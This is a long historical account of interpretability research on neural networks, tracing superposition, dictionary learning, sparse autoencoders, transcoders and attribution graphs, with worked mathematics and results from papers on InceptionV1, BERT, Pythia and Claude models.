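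The team therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer, allowed features to be negative, and trained the model to compute each feature's absolute value. Two neurons can do this exactly for one feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The model's 40 neurons could therefore handle only 20 features without sharing neurons between them, but the team gave the model 100 features.

On dense data, each neuron responded to a single feature. As the features became sparser, a few neurons responded to several of the less important ones, and on the sparsest data all 40 were highly polysemantic. The model still computed useful approximations. At intermediate sparsity it contained both single-feature and polysemantic neurons, as InceptionV1 does.

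This result mattered more for MLP layers than the pentagon did, because these layers compute as well as store. The researchers suggested that a real network might approximate a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. But absolute value is an easy case, since each output depends on only one input. They left open which other computations a network can perform in superposition.

### What was new

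Elhage and colleagues said that superposition was not a new idea. The earliest mention they knew of in artificial networks came from work on word vectors. Neuroscientists had discussed neurons that respond to several things since the 1960s, according to the forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, and Geoffrey Hinton was writing about causes of such mixing in artificial networks by 1981. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Paul Smolensky formally defined superposition in 1990 as representing two things together by the sum of their separate representations. His definition does not require more features than dimensions.

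The closest mathematics came from compressed sensing, which studies how to recover a long list of numbers from a small number of measurements. This is impossible in general, because many different lists give the same measurements. It often becomes possible if all but a few of the numbers are zero. To recover a list of n numbers with at most k nonzero entries, one needs a number of measurements m of at least the order of

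k log(n/k)

For 10,000 numbers with at most ten nonzero, the minimum number of measurements for compressed sensing is about 70, multiplied by a constant that depends on the exact problem. The toy model solves a similar problem with only one matrix multiplication and a ReLU, while compressed sensing methods can run a long search. The minimum for compressed sensing therefore also limits how much superposition the toy model can achieve, at least under certain conditions on W.

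A space of m dimensions has room for exponentially many almost perpendicular directions, but the model can recover fewer features than that. If each feature is present with a fixed probability, adding features also increases the number present at once, so the number the model can recover grows only in proportion to m. By the same formula, and again up to a constant, the model can recover about 22 features per dimension if each is present 1% of the time, and about 145 if each is present 0.1% of the time.

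Elhage and colleagues showed that a trained network can represent more features than it has dimensions, and they knew of no earlier clear demonstration of this. They also explained when it happens and why the same layer can contain both neurons that respond to a single feature and neurons that respond to several.

### Evidence from real networks

The researchers built sparse, separate features into their data, so their results cannot show that real data consist of such features or that real networks use them. They pointed out that the theory fits some facts about real models, such as that InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are more specific and therefore rarer. But they already knew these facts when they built the toy model, so the agreement is weak evidence for the theory.

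Polysemantic neurons can also exist without superposition. A network with 10,000 neurons might represent only ten features, each spread over many neurons. Almost every neuron would be polysemantic, but rotating the activations could separate the features perfectly. In superposition no rotation can do this, because there are more features than perpendicular directions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes this distinction and points out a likely flaw in the toy model. Training penalizes the toy model for every small false signal, whereas weak ones may not affect a real network.

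Later work has tested the claim that features are directions. One test used a transformer that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. At first, researchers could read the state of the board from its activations only with a nonlinear probe, which counted against the claim. Olah suggested that the model might be using different features. Neel Nanda then found support for the claim, which he describes in a comment on the toy-model paper. A linear probe worked well when it was used to classify pieces as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. Klindt and colleagues found similar evidence in a vision transformer, where the activations for a picture of an elephant plus those for a picture of a pink ball came close to the activations for a picture of both. Neither result shows that a network has more features than dimensions.

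*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) questions the claim that features are directions. If a feature were just a direction, scaling up all of a layer's activations should strengthen its features without changing their meaning. In InceptionV1, however, this changed what later layers represented.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) provides the most direct evidence from language models, using probes restricted to a few neurons at a time. Many neurons in early layers responded to large collections of unrelated short phrases, and small groups of these neurons picked out individual features. Some broader features, such as whether a text is Python code, seemed to have their own neurons. The study also estimated that the first quarter of MLP layers use much more superposition than the rest, but this estimate drew partly on the toy models, so it is not an independent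 check on them. Superposition therefore probably occurs in real language models, but less uniformly than the toy model might suggest. Researchers still disagreed in 2026 about whether it is the main obstacle to understanding these models.

### How early the experiment was possible

The pentagon model has ten weights and five biases. Some of the small models were hard to train, and for one experiment the team trained 1,000 copies at each setting and kept the best. Even this needs very little computing power. An ordinary computer could have done it by 2012, when ReLU networks were coming into wide use, and probably in the 1990s. The mathematics was also available by 2012, since the main results of compressed sensing date from the mid-2000s.

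The experiment uses nothing from the earlier interpretability papers. It contains no transformer, attention head or part of InceptionV1. The researchers explained why a linear model never uses superposition by borrowing a result from Andrew Saxe and colleagues' work on how linear networks learn. By the first test, then, the theory did not depend technically on either the vision work or the transformer work.

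The result of the second test is less certain. Researchers studying word vectors had arrived at the idea of superposition without any circuits research, but nobody seems to have run the decisive experiment before 2022. The puzzle was available by 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that single neurons in vision models were no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. Most people who build networks have little reason to care, because a network with mixed neurons works well. Mixed neurons are a serious problem only for someone who wants to explain a whole network neuron by neuron.

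The circuits work created the need for a theory of superposition. In InceptionV1, Olah's team could work around polysemantic neurons by studying neurons that each responded to a single feature, but language models had too few of these. Olah, who had worked on both the InceptionV1 and language model projects, suggested the toy model, and Nelson Elhage ran the first experiments. The theory therefore depended on the earlier work mainly for its motivation, though that dependence was strong. The earlier work also supplied some of the concepts, such as features as directions, but word vectors had made that idea familiar by 2013.

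It is harder to say how much time a larger effort would have saved. More than two years passed between *Zoom In* and the toy model, and no missing technical result accounts for the gap. Once a draft existed, researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced many of the experiments before publication, and the two at OpenAI did so "with very little fuss". A funder could have paid for the same experiment in 2020, since the hypothesis was already in print. But someone would still have had to realize that studying such a small model could teach them anything useful about a large one, and in 2020 the people best placed to realize this were busy interpreting the weights of curve detectors.

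## 2015 to 2023: dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders

If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, rotating its activations cannot separate the features, so researchers need another way to find their directions. One option is dictionary learning, which represents each vector in a dataset as a sum of a few elements from a large learned set. Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed an influential version in the 1990s as a theory of how the visual cortex represents images. Language researchers began using dictionary learning in the 2010s, well before the toy model of superposition gave interpretability researchers a reason to use it.

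### Word vectors and their senses

A word vector is a list of numbers, often about 300, that stands for a word. A program learns the vectors from a large body of text, so that words with similar uses get similar vectors, but the individual numbers rarely mean anything a person would recognize. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, converted vectors of 300 numbers into vectors of 3,000, about 91% of them zero. Apart from a minor extra term, they looked for the dictionary D and the codes a that minimized

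‖x − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁

Here x is a word's original vector. D has 3,000 columns, each a direction in the original space, and the vector a lists how much of each direction to use. The first term is the error in rebuilding x. In the second term, ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in a, and λ sets how much that sum counts. This penalty pushes most of the values in a to exactly zero.

To see whether the new dimensions meant anything, the team gave three judges sets of five words. Four of the words ranked highest on one dimension, and the fifth was an intruder that ranked low on it. In "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", for example, the intruder is "identity". The judges picked the intruder 57% of the time with the original vectors and 71% with the sparse ones, while guessing would give 20%. The sparse vectors also did better on most of the standard language tasks the team tried.

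Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, used a similar method on words with several meanings. "Tie" can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something. They argued that its vector is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have had:

v(tie) ≈ α₁v(tie₁) + α₂v(tie₂) + α₃v(tie₃)

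They called this "linear superposition", and the toy-model team later found no earlier mention of the idea in artificial networks. Under a simplified model of how text arises, Arora and colleagues proved that each weight matches how often the word has that sense. A word with two senses, one accounting for three-quarters of its uses, would have weights of 0.75 and 0.25. They checked this by merging 1,000 random pairs of words into made-up words with two meanings each. With one common type of word vector, the made-up words' vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the predicted mixtures, where 1 would mean the same direction.

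The formula alone is not enough to identify the senses, because one vector can be split into a sum in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues addressed this by making all words share about 2,000 directions, which they called atoms of discourse, and allowing each word only a few. An atom for clothing then has to work for "shoe" and "jacket" as well as "tie". This is again dictionary learning, and they named the 2015 work as one of their inspirations.

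### One dictionary for all of BERT

A word vector is the same wherever the word appears, whereas the vectors inside a transformer change with the context. In March 2021, Yun, Chen, Olshausen and LeCun applied dictionary learning to BERT, a transformer, in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. They built on earlier work that had split word vectors into weighted elements of meaning. In their example, the vector for "apple" has a weight of 0.22 on an element for mobile devices and IT, 0.16 on fruit, 0.11 on living things and 0.09 on desserts, with the remaining 0.42 left unnamed.

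They hypothesized that the vectors inside a transformer are also sparse sums of elements, which they called transformer factors. Each of BERT's 12 layers adds its results to what came before, so they expected a factor that appeared in one layer to persist in later ones. They therefore learned a single dictionary for all the layers. In each round of training, the program held the dictionary fixed while it searched for the best non-negative sparse codes for a batch of 200 vectors, then held the codes fixed while it adjusted the dictionary. Running 200,000 rounds took about two days on one gaming graphics card.

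One factor responded to the word "left". At BERT's input, it was just as active for "left" as a direction as for "left" as a verb. By the fourth layer, its highest activations all came from sentences in which somebody had left something. The team then used sentences in which people had marked each word's part of speech to train a simple classifier to tell, from this factor's activation alone, whether "left" was a verb. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, was 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT trained to identify parts of speech and 94.1% for an older program. The margin over BERT is tiny, and the classifier handled only one word, but the dictionary was learned without any information about parts of speech.

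Factors in later layers captured larger patterns. One responded to strings of adjectives, as in a sentence from a review that calls an album exhilarating, ecstatic and thrilling. Its activation was 9.5 on that sentence, 8.2 when the team replaced the adjectives with negative ones, and zero on an unrelated sentence. Another factor responded to repeated stretches of text on any topic. Olah's team explained later that year how attention heads can detect such repetition.

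Yun and colleagues tested their factors by varying the text, but they didn't change the factors inside BERT to see whether its predictions changed. Their evidence therefore shows that the factors track patterns in language, but not that BERT uses them. It is also unclear whether they found more factors than dimensions, as superposition would require. They wrote that the dictionary is typically larger than the number of dimensions, but the Anthropic researchers who took up the method in 2023 described the dictionary Yun and colleagues used as smaller.

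### The attempt to avoid superposition

"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) proposed that researchers could deal with superposition by training networks without it, by using dictionary learning to find the features after training, or by combining the two, training networks with less superposition so that their features would be easier to find. Anthropic tried all three. Training networks without superposition seemed the most attractive, because a network whose neurons each had one meaning would need no further decoding. It was also easy in the toy models, where adding a penalty on the hidden activations removed superposition, although the models then made larger errors.

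SoLU, the activation function that made more neurons explainable, was the first serious attempt in language models. It makes the neurons in a layer compete, so that (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). Its benefit was smaller in the largest models. Elhage and colleagues also found signs that it hid some features rather than removing them. Before the rescaling step, a feature spread over many neurons appears only as small activations that a researcher could easily overlook, but the rest of the network can still use it after that step.

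The team then went further and trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which makes superposition impossible. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that neurons still responded to several unrelated things, and explains why with a small example. Suppose exactly one of four equally likely features, A, B, C and D, is present at any time, and each determines a different next token. The model has one neuron, which can only be on or off, and its prediction depends only on that neuron's state.

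Language models train on cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty when the neuron is on and otherwise spreads its prediction evenly over three tokens, at a loss of ln 3. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, at a loss of ln 2.

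| Neuron is on for | Loss if A | Loss if B | Loss if C | Loss if D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | ln 3 | ln 3 | ln 3 | ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 |
| A and B | ln 2 | ln 2 | ln 2 | ln 2 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

The polysemantic neuron has lower cross-entropy loss even though nothing is in superposition, so training on cross-entropy will tend to produce such neurons however sparse the activations are. With squared error, the two solutions would tie, with an average loss of 0.5 each. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture could not make a language model's neurons fully interpretable, and gave up this approach. The example also shows a limit of dictionary learning, because the neuron's activation is the same for A and B, and no later analysis of it can distinguish A from B.

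### How a sparse autoencoder works

That left dictionary learning, and Bricken and colleagues tried several of the standard methods first. These overfitted, meaning they fitted the particular data too closely. They also need a separate search to find the code for each vector, which is slow for billions of vectors. The team also worried that a powerful search might recover features that the network itself cannot access. They settled on a weaker method, the sparse autoencoder, which replaces the search with a single layer of neurons. Since an MLP layer has much the same design, the autoencoder should be about as good at picking out features as the network is.

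Sparse autoencoders were not new either. *Position* (2025), an essay on their uses, traces them to work from 2011 that trained them on images, where they found features such as edges. Others had since used one on word vectors. In Anthropic's version, x is the list of activations of a layer and f is the longer list of feature activations:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The first line is the encoder, which works out how active each feature is. The second is the decoder, which rebuilds the layer's activations from the features. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, and b_e and b_d are biases. Training minimizes

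‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

which is the same trade-off between accuracy and sparsity as in the 2015 work on word vectors.

The toy model's pentagon, with five features in two dimensions, shows how the encoder can separate them. Suppose that only feature 1 is present, at full strength, that the rows of W_e are the five feature directions, and that b_d is zero. Multiplying x by W_e gives 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. If every entry of b_e is −0.31, the ReLU outputs 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the others. Making W_e and b_e about 1.45 times larger raises the output for feature 1 to about 1, its true strength.

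When several codes rebuild x equally well, the penalty determines which one training favors. In the pentagon, features 1 and 3 at full strength add up to the same vector as feature 2 at a strength of 0.62. The penalty is 2λ for the code with two features and 0.62λ for the code with one, so training favors the second. This is the right choice as long as features are rare, because two seldom occur together. But when features 1 and 3 are both present, the autoencoder encodes them as feature 2.

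The penalty also makes the feature activations too small. If the correct value is 2 and λ is 1, training minimizes (2 − f)² + f, which is lowest at f = 1.5.

### Two groups and one method

In December 2022, three months after the toy-model paper, Lee Sharkey and two colleagues at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published an unfinished report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They chose a set of directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, and generated each artificial data point by adding up a few of them. They then checked whether an autoencoder given only the data points would find the original directions. To their mild surprise, it did, over a fairly wide range of penalties and with dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary.

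Their results on a small six-layer language model were much less clear. Dictionaries of different sizes often contained different features, which suggested that the autoencoders had not found a fixed set of true ones. The researchers also had weak evidence of more than 100,000 features in a model whose vectors had only 256 dimensions. They worried that if that ratio held in large models, finding the features might cost more than training the models. Networks without superposition therefore looked increasingly attractive to them, while Anthropic's experiments were leading to the opposite view. Sharkey later suspected that they had trained these autoencoders too briefly, and regretted publishing the figure of 100,000.

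Sharkey then supervised a project by a group of mostly junior researchers, published in September 2023 as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). They mainly studied the residual stream of open models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Each autoencoder took less than an hour to train on one graphics processor.

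They scored the features automatically. GPT-4 read text on which a feature was active and described the feature, and GPT-3.5 used that description to predict the feature's activations on other text. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The first five features in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57, so some of the descriptions were poor or useless. On average, though, the features scored higher than single dimensions, random directions and the directions found by two older statistical methods. This advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one.

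Cunningham and colleagues also intervened on the model, which Yun's team had not done. They gave it sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", for which the right continuation is "Bob". They then copied in some feature activations from the same sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob". This moved the model's predictions toward those for the other sentence, with fewer changes than one of the older methods needed. The dictionaries still missed a lot. Replacing one layer's activations with rebuilt ones raised the smaller model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, from 25 to 40. The method also worked less well on MLP layers, where many features never became active.

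Anthropic's paper followed in October. The two efforts were separate but not fully independent, since both responded to the toy-model paper and the researchers were in touch. Trenton Bricken, the Anthropic paper's first author, had commented on a draft of the Conjecture report, and Adam Jermyn, a co-author, gave feedback on a draft by Cunningham and colleagues. Bricken and colleagues credited Sharkey's team for focusing on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still exploring them as one of several options. Sharkey estimated that the December report had saved Anthropic's line of research between 0.1 and 4 months.

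### 512 neurons and 4,096 features

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. It was slightly more complex than the models of 2021, which had no MLP layer. They trained autoencoders on the MLP layer's activations for 8 billion tokens, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and concentrated on one with 4,096.

One of its features responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script, but these make up 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No neuron responds similarly. The neuron whose activations most closely match the feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic a small part. When the researchers switched the feature off, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. When they held various features at a high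 value, the model generated text that fitted the interpretations of those features. The autoencoder had no information about the model's output during training, so these effects are good evidence that the model uses the features. However, the researchers chose the Arabic feature partly because it is easy to test.

For a fairer sample, Jermyn rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. Earlier studies had mostly looked at the examples with the highest activations, which can make a polysemantic neuron seem to have one meaning, so Jermyn rated 412 sets of examples from across the whole range of activations. The team regarded scores above 8 as quite interpretable. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which means that Jermyn could not suggest what a typical neuron might represent. The difference is large, but it rests on the judgment of one person, who was also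 an author. Features also did better in an automated test, in which Anthropic's model Claude used descriptions of features and neurons to guess which tokens each one made more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The team also trained a second transformer from a different random start. The typical feature had a close counterpart there, with a median activation correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. When they shuffled the weights of the original model, the dictionary mostly contained features for single tokens and others that made little sense. Interpretable features therefore don't arise just from applying the method to text.

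It was harder to tell how much of the layer the features explained. Replacing the layer's activations with ones rebuilt from the features harmed the model's predictions 21% as much as removing the layer's contribution entirely. With the largest dictionary, this fell to about 5%. Both figures include features that nobody had interpreted.

The results also contradicted part of the theory. Features in the toy model were distinct and spread out fairly evenly, which suggested that a real layer would contain a definite number of them. In the real model, similar features had similar directions, and larger dictionaries split them further. A dictionary with 512 features had one that responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary with 4,096 had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. The researchers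 concluded that the theory had been missing something crucial and that there might be no correct number of features, although they had become more confident that some version of superposition was true.

### What the theory added

Technically, sparse autoencoders depended very little on the toy-model paper. Their equations come from research on sparse coding and autoencoders that predates all the circuits work. The theory did help with testing, because it suggested making artificial data with known features, and Bricken and colleagues called this crucial to their early progress. They also used the 2021 framework for transformers to work out which tokens each feature made more likely. Neither was necessary for training an autoencoder or looking at its features.

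Yun and colleagues reached the main idea without the theory. They decomposed BERT's activations into sparse, mostly understandable elements 18 months before the toy-model paper and about 30 months before *Towards Monosemanticity*. They had come from neuroscience and word vectors, and cited no circuits research. They used a slower algorithm than the later teams, although sparse autoencoders had already existed for a decade.

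External inputs don't explain the delay either. BERT dates from 2018, and the graphics card that Yun's team used was on sale in 2017. Automated scoring made the 2023 results more convincing, and it required models like GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. But Jermyn's ratings and the experiments that switched features on and off didn't need such models.

Even so, no field grew out of the 2021 work. One likely reason is that Yun and colleagues offered dictionary learning as a visualization tool to supplement probes, and there were many such tools. The theory of superposition made the same procedure a possible solution to a problem that had stopped a whole research program. If features were sparse directions that outnumbered the neurons, a dictionary might eventually list everything a network represents, including anything dangerous. That gave researchers a reason to use dictionaries much larger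 than the layer, to check whether the model used the features, and to continue when the first results were poor. Without the theory, Conjecture's researchers might well have stopped after their poor results on a language model.

Researchers therefore needed the theory as motivation. Once it existed, the next step came quickly. A first report appeared after three months, and two groups had convincing results within 13 months. The two groups published at nearly the same time, but this is weak evidence about whether the theory was needed, because both had started from it.

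### The charge of reinvention

Early in 2023, before most of these results, the AI safety interpretability researcher Stephen Casper accused the safety community of reinventing and renaming existing research. Superposition and polysemantic neurons were among his main examples. Machine learning researchers had studied "entangled" representations under that name since 2012, he wrote, and had done enough work on separating them to fill a survey. Casper thought Olah's early papers had barely engaged with this work, though he found the toy-model paper much more thorough. He also pointed out that making neurons compete, as SoLU does, was an old idea, and that a well-known vision network had used a form of it in 2012. In his view, the new vocabulary had split researchers into two groups that worked on the same problem without learning from each other.

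One reader replied that reframing and reinventing things is valuable and that Casper had caricatured the case for it. Casper asked to hear the stronger case. Another reader thought some of the criticisms were too strong, and that understanding small mechanisms deeply can prove useful in ways that are hard to predict.

Bricken and colleagues distinguished superposition from entanglement, which answers part of the criticism. Researchers studying entanglement usually look for as many factors as there are dimensions, but under the theory of superposition there are more factors than dimensions, so methods built for the first problem can't solve the second. The distinction is a weaker defense for dictionary learning, which language researchers had used since 2015 to find more directions than dimensions. The full title of the 2021 paper on BERT describes a transformer's vectors as "a linear superposition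 of transformer factors".

Casper was therefore largely right about the method, but its history also supports the reply. Dictionary learning for transformers was published in March 2021, with an interactive website, but few people built on it until the theory of superposition gave them a reason to. However, Anthropic spent much of the following year on networks without superposition and on other forms of dictionary learning, and paying closer attention to the earlier work might have shortened that search.

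## 2024 to 2025: from features to attribution graphs

The 2023 dictionaries listed many features in a small model's layer, but they did not show how a model uses those features to get from a question to an answer. It was also unclear whether dictionary learning would work on the large models that people use. In 2024 Anthropic tried it on one of its commercial models, while other researchers began joining features into circuits.

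### Thirty-four million features

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The researchers trained them on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

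One feature is active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the team held this feature at ten times its highest observed value, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. Another feature responds to many kinds of error in code. When the team set it to a large negative value, Claude ignored a bug and predicted what the program would have printed without it.

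The dictionaries were far from complete. About 65% of the features in the largest one never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use. Claude could list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them. Rare concepts needed larger dictionaries, and the team estimated that one appearing once in a billion tokens would get its own feature only in a dictionary with about a billion working features.

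Templeton and colleagues also looked for the steps of an inference. They gave Claude the text "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and estimated how much each feature raised the score of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". The five most important features represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active, so a researcher who looked only at the most active features would probably have missed it. The team called the example somewhat cherry-picked. All five features came from the same layer, so the result did not show how one led to another.

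### Circuits found by patching

Other researchers were already tracing connections without learned features. Their main tool was activation patching, which copies a component's activation from one run of the model into a run on a slightly different text. If the prediction changes, that component carries information the prediction depends on.

The best-known result concerns sentences like the one Cunningham and colleagues used, which names Alice twice and requires the model to predict "Bob" as the recipient of the snack. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, finds this indirect object, and identified a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that one name occurs twice, others make later heads attend less to that name, and the last group copies the remaining name into the prediction.

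Finding such a circuit by hand took a lot of work. In 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated part of this work with a program called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). ACDC works backward from the output, patches one connection at a time, and removes the connection if the output barely changes. It finds which components matter, but someone still has to work out what they do. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues argued that such circuits are hard to use because heads and neurons often have several unrelated roles.

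### Circuits made of features

Marks and colleagues therefore patched features instead. They trained sparse autoencoders throughout Pythia-70M, a small open model, and treated the resulting features as parts of the model. They added whatever an autoencoder failed to reconstruct as an "error" component, which the circuit could include without anyone interpreting it.

The main test was subject-verb agreement. The verb should be "is" after "The teacher" and "are" after "The teachers". Let m be the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". A feature's effect is the change in m when its activation on "The teacher" is replaced with its activation on "The teachers".

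Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so the team estimated these effects from gradients. A gradient measures how quickly m changes as a feature's activation changes. If a feature's gradient is 0.5 and patching raises its activation from 0 to 4, its estimated effect is 0.5 × 4 = 2. The simplest version estimates every feature's effect at once from two ordinary runs of the model and one backward calculation. The team mostly used a slower version that averages the gradient over ten intermediate points, because an estimate from a single point can be inaccurate when m does not change linearly with the activation.

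Fewer than 100 features and error components accounted for most of the model's performance on agreement, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. However, the feature circuits explained far less without the error components of the residual stream. The circuit the team interpreted in most detail had 86 components and accounted for only 21% of the model's performance.

Marks and colleagues also used feature circuits to make a classifier rely less on gender. They trained the classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using biographies in which gender perfectly predicted profession. On balanced data, it identified the profession correctly only 62% of the time. A person then read through the features in its circuit and removed those that seemed to concern gender, which raised the accuracy to 88%. Marks and colleagues said the main obstacle to using their method on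 larger models was training the autoencoders.

### Why transcoders make connections readable

The connections in these circuits held only for the inputs tested. Earlier features affect later ones through MLP layers, whose neurons respond to combinations of features. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(p + q − 1), where p and q are the activations of two earlier features. Raising p from 0 to 1 has no effect on the neuron if q is 0, but raises its activation from 0 to 1 if q is 1. The strength of the first feature's connection to later features therefore depends on what else is in the text.

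Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided this problem by replacing the MLP layer itself. A transcoder has the same design as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the layer's output from its input. Training minimizes

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output and z is the list of its feature activations. Others had already suggested the idea without exploring it.

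Each transcoder feature reads one direction from the residual stream and writes another. Between a feature in one layer and a feature in a later one, the direct path through the stream involves only addition. If the earlier feature has activation z and writes in direction d, and the later feature reads direction e, the contribution is

z × (d · e)

For example, if d = (1, 2) and e = (2, 1), the dot product is 4, and an activation of 0.5 contributes 2. The dot product comes from the trained weights, so only the activation changes from text to text. With autoencoders, patching might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature in one sentence, but not whether English surnames would too. Transcoder weights provide evidence about both kinds of surname.

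This would be of little use if transcoder features were harder to understand than autoencoder features, but a small blind comparison gave no sign that they were. Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features.

### How to build an attribution graph

In March 2025 Anthropic extended this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, its smaller commercial model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, began by training a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer but can write to the output of that layer and every later one. The prediction for the third MLP layer, for instance, is

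ŷ₃ = W₁→₃a₁ + W₂→₃a₂ + W₃→₃a₃

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the feature activations in the first three layers, and each W holds the weights with which one layer's features write to the third. This makes the graphs shorter. On a prompt about capital cities, separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven steps that all represented Copenhagen, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer.

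The team then replaced all the model's MLP layers with the transcoder and called the result a replacement model. In a test on an 18-layer research model, using a dictionary of 10 million features, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. The test covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest cases.

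To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues corrected the replacement model. They froze the attention patterns and the numbers used to rescale activations at the values they had in the original model on that prompt. They also added an error term wherever the transcoder's output differed from the original's. The resulting "local" replacement model has exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but only because the error terms make up the difference. The match therefore doesn't show that the two models work in the same way.

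With attention frozen, the total input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. These contributions are the edges of the attribution graph. As in Dunefsky's method, each edge from a feature is the feature's activation multiplied by a weight. Here the weight also includes any paths through the frozen attention heads.

Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the team kept only those with the most influence on the output, including indirect influence. Suppose features for Texas provide 60% of the input to a feature that promotes "Austin", and that feature provides half the input to the output. The indirect path then has an influence of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A direct edge worth 0.1 would bring the total to 0.4. If A is a table of all the direct shares, the total influence along paths of every length is

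B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Pruning typically removed about nine-tenths of the nodes while reducing the behavior explained by only 20%. Researchers then grouped similar features by hand, because no automatic method they tried was good enough.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a dictionary of 30 million features. Its first example was the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model may have worked this out in two steps or memorized a connection between Dallas and Austin.

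The graph contained both an indirect and a direct route from Dallas to "Austin". In the indirect route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated a group that promotes the names of capitals. Together, the Texas and capital groups activated features that promote "Austin". The direct route consisted of edges from the Dallas features to "Austin".

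The team tested this account by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the group that promotes capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing that group led to answers that were not capitals. The team then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model represents the state before naming its capital, since a memorized link from Dallas to Austin would not produce the capital of California.

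Some findings were harder to predict. When Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the preceding line break. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made Claude write a different line ending in "habit". The team found such planned words in only about half the poems they examined.

### How reliable the graphs are

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these describe only a small part of what the model does.

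Tests of the method had mixed results. For pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature, where 1 would mean the same ordering. When the researchers changed a feature in both the original model and the local replacement model, the effects one layer later were similar, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries seemed to increase these differences slightly. The intervention tests were also fairly coarse, because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features and chose the layer where the effect was largest. The way they carried out the interventions guaranteed some agreement between features, so they treated changes in the model's answer as the best evidence.

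The frozen attention patterns cause a more basic problem. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt", an induction head can predict "Sally". An attribution graph shows that "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to it. The 2021 work on two-layer models could explain this, and Ameisen and colleagues admitted that their method might count as a regression in such cases. Error terms hid the explanation in other cases. When a request for malicious software used scrambled capitals and spelling, nearly all the nodes on those words were error terms, so the team could not trace why Claude refused.

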